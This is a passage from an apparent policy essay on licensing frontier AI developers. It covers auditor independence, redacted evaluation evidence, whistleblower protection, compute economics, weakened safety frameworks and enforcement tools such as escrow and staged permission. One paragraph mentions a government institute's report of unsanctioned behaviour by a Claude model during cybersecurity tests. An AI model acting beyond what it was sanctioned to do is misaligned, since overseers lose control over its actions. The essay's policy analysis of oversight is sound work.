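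*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) has an appendix on the risks of "auditee pays" models, in which the audited company pays the auditor, and on the alternatives. Some of the licensing plans include random assignment and a fund run by the regulator, so that the company would neither choose its auditor nor pay it directly. But a regulator can assign auditors only if enough good ones exist. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that there is no independent private market for this work yet, so the government has to do it first.

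### How much evidence should the public see?

In a separate project, METR spent about 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. Most of the evaluators concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier on well-specified tasks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and describe the important redactions, but readers could not check how well the evidence supported those conclusions.

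Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

Cotra (2026), who works at METR, thinks companies' claims about losing control of AI are still too vague to verify. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, she therefore argues that evaluators should investigate as scientists do and publish as much of their evidence as possible. Outsiders could then judge the evaluators too, and a company would gain less from hiring a lenient one.

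McCandlish's argument justifies keeping some details from the public, but not from a regulator. Courts can hear trade secrets in private, so a claim can be proved without making the evidence public. The regulator should receive the full evidence and decide which redactions are necessary. The developer should not make that decision alone, because it has a reason to hide embarrassing facts as well as dangerous ones.

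### Protecting employees who speak up

Employees often know about a broken promise before any evaluator does. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October 2026 and said publicly that AI companies were not nearly careful enough. Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* also describes how OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers that same week.

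OpenAI said the three researchers had broken its rules on sensitive information, and denied firing them for raising safety concerns. They dispute this. One of them, Tomek Korbak, reported being told the problem was how they had communicated with METR, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. Outsiders do not have enough evidence to decide who is right, but other employees may now hesitate to tell an evaluator something their managers would prefer to keep quiet.

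California's SB 53 protects some of these employees. It bars developers from punishing staff who manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. It does not cover reports to outside evaluators. A license that relies on evaluators should protect safety staff, engineers and contractors who speak to them. It could still forbid employees to give evaluators information unrelated to safety.

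### Do governments have enough people?

Government testers avoid some of the conflicts of interest that private evaluators face, but they need staff, money and access. In 2023, Britain gave £100 million to start the body that became its AI Security Institute. The following year, Congress allowed up to $10 million for the American institute that became CAISI.

Placing six examiners at each of five frontier developers would take a staff of 30. If each examiner cost $500,000, including equipment and support, the government would need $15 million a year before paying for any large experiments. That is more than Congress first gave the American institute, but very little compared with what the developers spend. Hiring the examiners may be harder than funding them, because the developers are competing for the same experts.

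Britain's institute has shown that government testing can produce evidence independent of a company's account. It published a report on unsanctioned behavior by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 during the institute's own cybersecurity tests. Schuett and colleagues expect regulators to be better at judging whether a company's precautions are adequate than at writing detailed technical rules. Judging precautions still requires people who can distinguish a careful test from one that was designed to suit the company.

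A regulator would struggle to hire enough people to read all the records. When Anthropic searched its 481 million transcripts, a first scan selected 9.2 million for closer review. At five minutes each, one person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 383 years to read them. Anthropic used Claude instead. A regulator would also have to use AI, but it should not rely only on a model from the company it is inspecting. It could have a different model repeat the search, ask people to read a random sample, and plant some known violations to see how many the search misses.

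## Would the bargain survive the costs and competition of AI development?

Even with enough inspectors, a regulator would be supervising an industry very different from electricity. An AI developer replaces its chips every few years, competes with rivals only months behind, and could move some of its work abroad.

| | Electric utility | Frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Life of the main assets | About 40 years | About five years for chips |
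| Ability to move | Almost none | It can copy a model abroad, but not a data center |
| Rivals | Usually none in its territory | Several |
| Replacement | Someone must run the same network | Customers can switch if a rival has enough computing power |

If a large developer closed suddenly, a rival might not have enough chips to serve its customers. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) cites an estimate by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, that Anthropic receives 55 percent of what businesses spend on connecting their software to AI models, and OpenAI 31 percent. If all of Anthropic's business customers moved to OpenAI, OpenAI's sales of this kind would nearly triple, and it would probably need the chips that Anthropic had been using.

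### What short-lived chips do to the bargain

Suppose a government used the utility formula to promise a 10 percent return on $100 billion of equipment. Leaving out running costs, the owner would need $12.5 billion in revenue in the first year if it wrote the equipment off over 40 years, or $30 billion that year if it wrote the equipment off over five.

| | Power plant, 40 years | Chips, five years |
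|---|---|---|
| Depreciation in the first year | $2.5 billion | $20 billion |
| Return in the first year | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Total in the first year | $12.5 billion | $30 billion |
| Investment not yet recovered after two years | $95 billion | $60 billion |
| Total over the life of the asset | $305 billion | $130 billion |

A guarantee for chips would therefore cost customers or taxpayers more than twice as much in the first year. It would cost less in total, because the owner gets its money back sooner, but the chips would then need replacing. Keeping a data center equipped for 40 years would take eight sets of chips. If each set cost $100 billion, the public would pay about $1 trillion, though later sets would do far more computing.

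The short lives of chips and models also help the regulator. A developer needs new chips every few years and new models more often. If it needs permission for each generation, the regulator can regularly check whether it has kept its promises, and can refuse permission before the developer has spent most of the money. South Carolina gave up that chance by approving the V.C. Summer reactors only once, at the start.

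The developer also has less to fear from hold-up, because after two years it has recovered 40 percent of its investment, compared with 5 percent for the power plant. It may therefore accept a license that offers only permission to sell.

### Contracts that outlast the chips

Long-term contracts cancel part of this advantage. In September 2026 Reuters reported on Anthropic's confidential draft prospectus, the document a company prepares before selling shares to the public. Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade on computing from six partners, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, which carried the report. About 80 percent was non-cancelable or payable whether or not Anthropic used the equipment:

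| Partner | Commitment | Can Anthropic get out of it? |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | $161.2 billion | Largely not |
| Google | $111.1 billion | No, it must pay any shortfall |
| Amazon | $110 billion | No, on similar terms |
| xAI | Up to $84.5 billion | Largely, with 90 days' notice |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | Only if Microsoft seriously breaches the contract |
| AMD | More than $20 billion | Not stated |

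The total has since grown. Anthropic's November filing lists $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, some of which run until 2045, so this figure covers a longer period than the earlier total. Of this, $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027. Anthropic took in about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $68 billion a year at that pace.

These payments continue if a regulator delays a model. During a six-week delay, Anthropic would owe about $8 billion without the extra revenue it had expected from the new model. This increases what a developer saves by breaking its promise, which is one side of the condition for compliance. The developer may also doubt that officials would ever revoke its license, because defaulting on these payments would hurt suppliers and lenders.

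Anthropic isn't close to default. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and credit lines at the end of September, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*, and it has since raised more by selling shares. But a developer that borrowed heavily and then lost customers could end up like Thames Water, whose shareholders had nothing left to lose from a fine.

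The same article describes a $63 billion lease under which others would also lose money if Anthropic stopped paying. Broadcom would cover the gap between 72.5 percent of the outstanding amount and the equipment's sale price. For example, if Anthropic still owed $40 billion and the chips sold for $15 billion, Broadcom would pay $14 billion and the lenders would lose $11 billion. An analyst at the ratings agency KBRA considers these chips, which Broadcom makes to Google's design, harder to lease to someone else than Nvidia's because fewer customers can use them. Because a developer's equipment can be resold, less of its cost is sunk than with a half-built reactor, but much of the money would still be lost.

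### How developers have changed their promises

Developers have cited competition when weakening their safety frameworks. When OpenAI announced a new version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) in April 2025, it warned that "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. Fortune (2025) also reported criticism of a change that made testing for disinformation voluntary.

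Anthropic went further in February 2026. The previous version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), had called itself "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. The new version dropped that language. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, compare the two for GovAI, a research organization. The main changes were:

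| Subject | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Risks Anthropic cannot control | Stop training and release | No promise to stop |
| Model theft by hostile states | Stronger security once models reach a set level | Stronger security recommended for the whole industry |
| AI that automates research | A written case that the risks are acceptable, once AI can do an entry-level researcher's job | No promised case, and a higher threshold: AI progress at twice its earlier pace |
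| Safeguards already in use | Keep them | Keep them |

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons: its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, governments were prioritizing growth and competitiveness, and one company could not meet the strictest requirements alone. It cited a finding by RAND, a research institute, that the most demanding level of security was "currently not possible". The new policy instead sets out safety plans as public goals, which the company says are not "hard commitments".

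Williams and Freund accept that a developer that stops alone may fall behind less careful rivals, and note that a footnote in Anthropic's old policy already let it lower its safeguards if competitors lacked similar ones. But many people had understood the promise to be binding, and Anthropic did not correct them. Mowshowitz says the company abandoned a commitment not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. Both accounts can be right, because Anthropic may have had good reasons to change the promise even though anyone who relied on it had no remedy.

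A smaller revision is more worrying because Anthropic made it just as the promise was about to become burdensome. In May 2025, the company first applied its stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. That same month, it narrowed the security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, according to its list of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic called the revision minor, and it may have been, but a licensed company would have had to explain it to a regulator before making it.

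Pressure has also pushed developers toward caution. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began rewriting its Preparedness Framework to make it stricter and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In September it halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns (KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*). On November 30, eleven days after its stock market debut, Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. It had also paused general releases of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

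Anthropic's shares rose almost 16 percent that day, so investors evidently didn't punish the company for the delay. They may have been reacting to something else in the announcement, such as Anthropic's growing use of its own AI to replace software bought from other companies.

Anthropic still does much less on its own than it wants the law to require. It is trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a legal minimum of about 60 to 90 days for every frontier developer, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Some of the gap may reflect caution about an untested measure, but a longer wait also puts a company at much less of a disadvantage if its rivals have to wait too.

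Other precautions have a similar problem. OpenAI's new monitoring has an overhead of about 20 percent of computing, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent 58 percent of its revenue on computing and infrastructure and made a small operating loss. If a company with those costs had to spend 20 percent more on all of its computing, the increase would equal almost 12 percent of its revenue. Unlike a utility, a developer that raised its prices to cover this might lose customers to a rival without the monitoring.

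### When a weak rule lowers safety

A legal minimum can correct this, but a badly placed one can make safety worse. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models two companies that work on the same product in turn and share the revenue. A developer builds a general model and chooses how safe to make it. A specialist, such as a medical software company, then adapts the model and can make it safer.

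In the simplest version, revenue is *rs*, where *s* is the final level of safety and *r* is what customers pay for each unit of it. The developer pays *ad*² to reach safety level *d*. The specialist pays *b*(*s* – *d*)² to raise safety from *d* to *s*, so each extra unit costs more than the last. The model assumes both companies obey the rules and either can walk away if it would lose money.

Suppose customers pay $10 million for each point of safety, the companies split the revenue equally, and adding *x* points costs either of them *x*² × $100,000. Their best choices are then:

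| Legal minimum | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 25 | 50 | $187.5 million | $187.5 million |
| 40 for the specialist's product | 0 | 40 | 40 | $200 million | $40 million |
| 50 for the developer's model | 50 | 25 | 75 | $125 million | $312.5 million |
| 50 for the model and 100 for the product | 50 | 50 | 100 | $250 million | $250 million |

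The minimum of 40 lowers safety because the developer, knowing the specialist must reach it anyway, stops its own safety work and leaves the specialist with the whole cost. Laufer and colleagues prove that, in this version of the model, whenever both companies receive some of the revenue, there is a weak minimum on the specialist alone that lowers safety. A minimum at or above the level the companies would have reached by themselves cannot lower safety in this way.

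With suitable minimums on both companies, safety doubles and both earn more. They could not have achieved this with an informal agreement, because without the law neither would believe the other's promise. Once the developer had added 50 points, the specialist would earn $312.5 million by adding only 25, instead of $250 million by adding the promised 50. The developer would expect this and add less itself.

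The model's main weakness is its assumption that customers pay for safety. Much of the harm could fall on people who aren't customers, so real companies may gain less from a strict rule than the two companies in the model do. The model also leaves out competition between developers. Even so, the model is a good argument against regulating only the businesses that use AI, and against setting a minimum below what careful developers already do.

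### Foreign rivals

A national rule cannot bind every rival. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A six-week delay would use up about an eighth to a quarter of that lead if Chinese developers kept working at the same pace. American developers could eventually lose the lead if they repeated the delay for every model.

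This argument is strongest against long delays and much weaker against inspections, incident reports and working monitors, which need not slow a developer much. Better security may even protect the lead by making models harder to steal.

Amodei wants to keep China behind while American companies slow down, by restricting its access to advanced chips and preventing model theft, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He also notes that some coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support. President Trump rejected a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to preserve an American monopoly. An international minimum standard therefore looks unlikely soon, and a license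 should not depend on one.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic adds to the race by competing at the frontier to set a good example. He has a point, since a careful company that keeps up with its rivals also gives them a reason to hurry.

### Could a developer simply leave?

A developer could also respond to a strict license by moving. It can't move its existing data centers, but when its chips wear out, it can install the next set in another country. Because the chips are short-lived, the developer regularly gets a chance to leave instead of returning to the regulator.

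Whether a developer benefits from moving abroad depends on what the license covers. If it needs a license to sell to American customers, it gains little by training its models elsewhere. The European Union's rules already apply to models sold there, wherever they were developed. A license to train models is easier to escape, so it would need to be backed by controls on where advanced chips can go.

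A country's influence over developers also depends on the size of its market. If complying with its license costs $300 million a year, a developer that earns $200 million there will stop selling, while one that earns $10 billion will stay. Small countries could gain influence by accepting one another's inspections, so that a developer pays for them once and gets access to all their markets.

### When the government needs the developer

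A government may hesitate to punish a company whose models its own departments use. It may also use its power over the company for purposes other than enforcing safety commitments. On February 24, 2026, the day Anthropic published its weaker framework, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until the end of the week to relax its rules on military use, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. Those rules barred domestic surveillance and autonomous killing. The rules were separate from the framework, and there is no good evidence that the ultimatum caused the framework to change.

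But the dispute shows why a defense department should not control a developer's license. The department could threaten a company that had kept its safety promises, or forgive one that had broken them but was useful to the military. An independent agency would reduce both dangers, especially if a court could review its decisions. Departments that rely on AI should also test a second developer's model in advance, so that suspending the first developer's license doesn't stop their work.

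### Money held in escrow

A license could require a developer to deposit money in escrow with a neutral third party, which would release it to the state after a proven breach. The regulator could then collect a penalty without waiting for the developer to pay, whereas Ofwat has had to wait for payment from Thames Water. The developer's other creditors would have no claim on the money if the law set up the deposit properly.

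The deposit has to be large enough to offset the gain from releasing a model early. Suppose a new model would add $10 billion a year to profits. A developer that skipped promised safety work to release it six weeks early would gain about $1.15 billion. If the chance of getting caught were 40 percent, the deposit would have to be at least $2.9 billion. If the developer paid 10 percent a year for capital and earned 4 percent on the deposit, maintaining the deposit would cost it about $170 million a year.

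Anthropic could afford the deposit, but a new company probably couldn't. The regulator should therefore base its size on what each developer stands to gain from a breach. The regulator should also keep forfeited money out of its budget, so it has no financial reason to find violations.

### Permission in stages

Granting permission in stages would reduce the pressure on both sides. Amodei wants developers to assess a frontier model's risks when they start training it, when they start using it internally, and before they release it. Authorities could block any of these steps if the risk was unacceptable.

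Suppose a developer plans to spend $3 billion on training and has to pass a review after the first $500 million. A refusal at that point would waste far less money than a refusal at the end, and officials would have a partly trained model to test.

The developer would still owe its suppliers for the computing power it reserved, but it might not have to leave the chips idle. Anthropic has had more demand than it can serve and runs its computing as a single pool, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Anthropic could therefore use at least some of that capacity for customers or safety research until the regulator was satisfied.

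A license could also require that a minimum share of a developer's computing contracts let the developer suspend payments if it loses permission to train. Anthropic's deal with xAI, which Anthropic can largely cancel with 90 days' notice, shows that some suppliers will agree to flexible terms. Suppliers would charge more for that risk, but officials could then refuse permission without fear of bankrupting the company.

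### Penalties and minimums that keep up

With preset penalties, a developer knows in advance what a breach will cost and is protected from arbitrary punishment. But a fixed sum quickly becomes trivial in this industry. A $10 million fine would have been almost 1 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2025. A year later it would have been 0.06 percent, because revenue had grown fourteenfold. The penalty should therefore be a percentage of revenue.

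Oakland set its cable company's fine in advance and then reduced it, so an AI regulator shouldn't be able to waive a penalty alone. A court or independent board could decide whether to waive it after a public hearing. For some breaches, a fine isn't enough. If a developer turns off the monitors on a dangerous model, it should automatically have to stop using the model until the monitors are working again.

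A law holding every frontier developer in the market to the same minimum standard would do the most to relieve commercial pressure, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could then cite a less careful domestic rival as a reason to weaken its promises. Amodei would let states set stricter rules, so that a weak federal standard would not prevent stronger protections.

However, developers cannot meet a legal minimum that requires a precaution that is not yet possible. If nobody yet knows how to protect a model from the most capable foreign spies, for example, lawmakers can either require developers to stop before building a model that needs such protection or openly accept the risk.

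### Fixed dates for review

Anthropic issued four versions of its framework between February and May 2026. Some changes were improvements, such as letting the independent trust that oversees the company request outside reviews. A license should allow changes like these but require the regulator's agreement before the developer weakens a promise.

A two-year license with a fixed review date would suit the pace of the industry better than a utility's permit with no expiry date. The developer would know its main terms for two years, and the regulator could tighten them at the review without proving a breach. The law would still need to give the regulator an emergency power for dangers that could not wait until the review.

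The law would also have to specify what happens if the regulator misses the deadline. California's wildfire certificates stay valid while the state considers a new request, which is reasonable for a service people already depend on. A developer could likewise keep running its existing models during a delay, but should have to wait before releasing a more capable one. To discourage officials from blocking a company by doing nothing, the law could let the developer ask a court to order a decision.

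### A manager for a developer that loses its license

The last remedy would make it easier to revoke a developer's license. A court could appoint a manager to keep the developer's existing models running safely while customers moved elsewhere or another company bought the business. The manager would stop training new models, but the arrangement would otherwise resemble the special administration available for Thames Water.

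Anthropic's finances look better than Thames Water's, at least at first. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in revenue and spent $2.4 billion serving customers. After partner fees and marketing, it kept about 66 cents of every dollar. Most of its computing costs came from training, research and internal use, and a manager could stop much of that work.

But the long-term contracts could use up that income. A manager would need legal power to postpone payments to suppliers, and time to lease unwanted chips to other companies. Suppliers would know about this power when they signed, so they might ask for higher prices or larger guarantees.

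The manager would also have to act quickly. A model that nobody improves may lose customers within months, and attackers would keep looking for ways around its safeguards. The manager would need the developer's security staff, and the law could require the company to set aside money to retain them. Each developer should write instructions for running its models and have an approved outsider test those instructions every year, because an outsider who had never practiced might run a model less securely than the company that had just lost its license.
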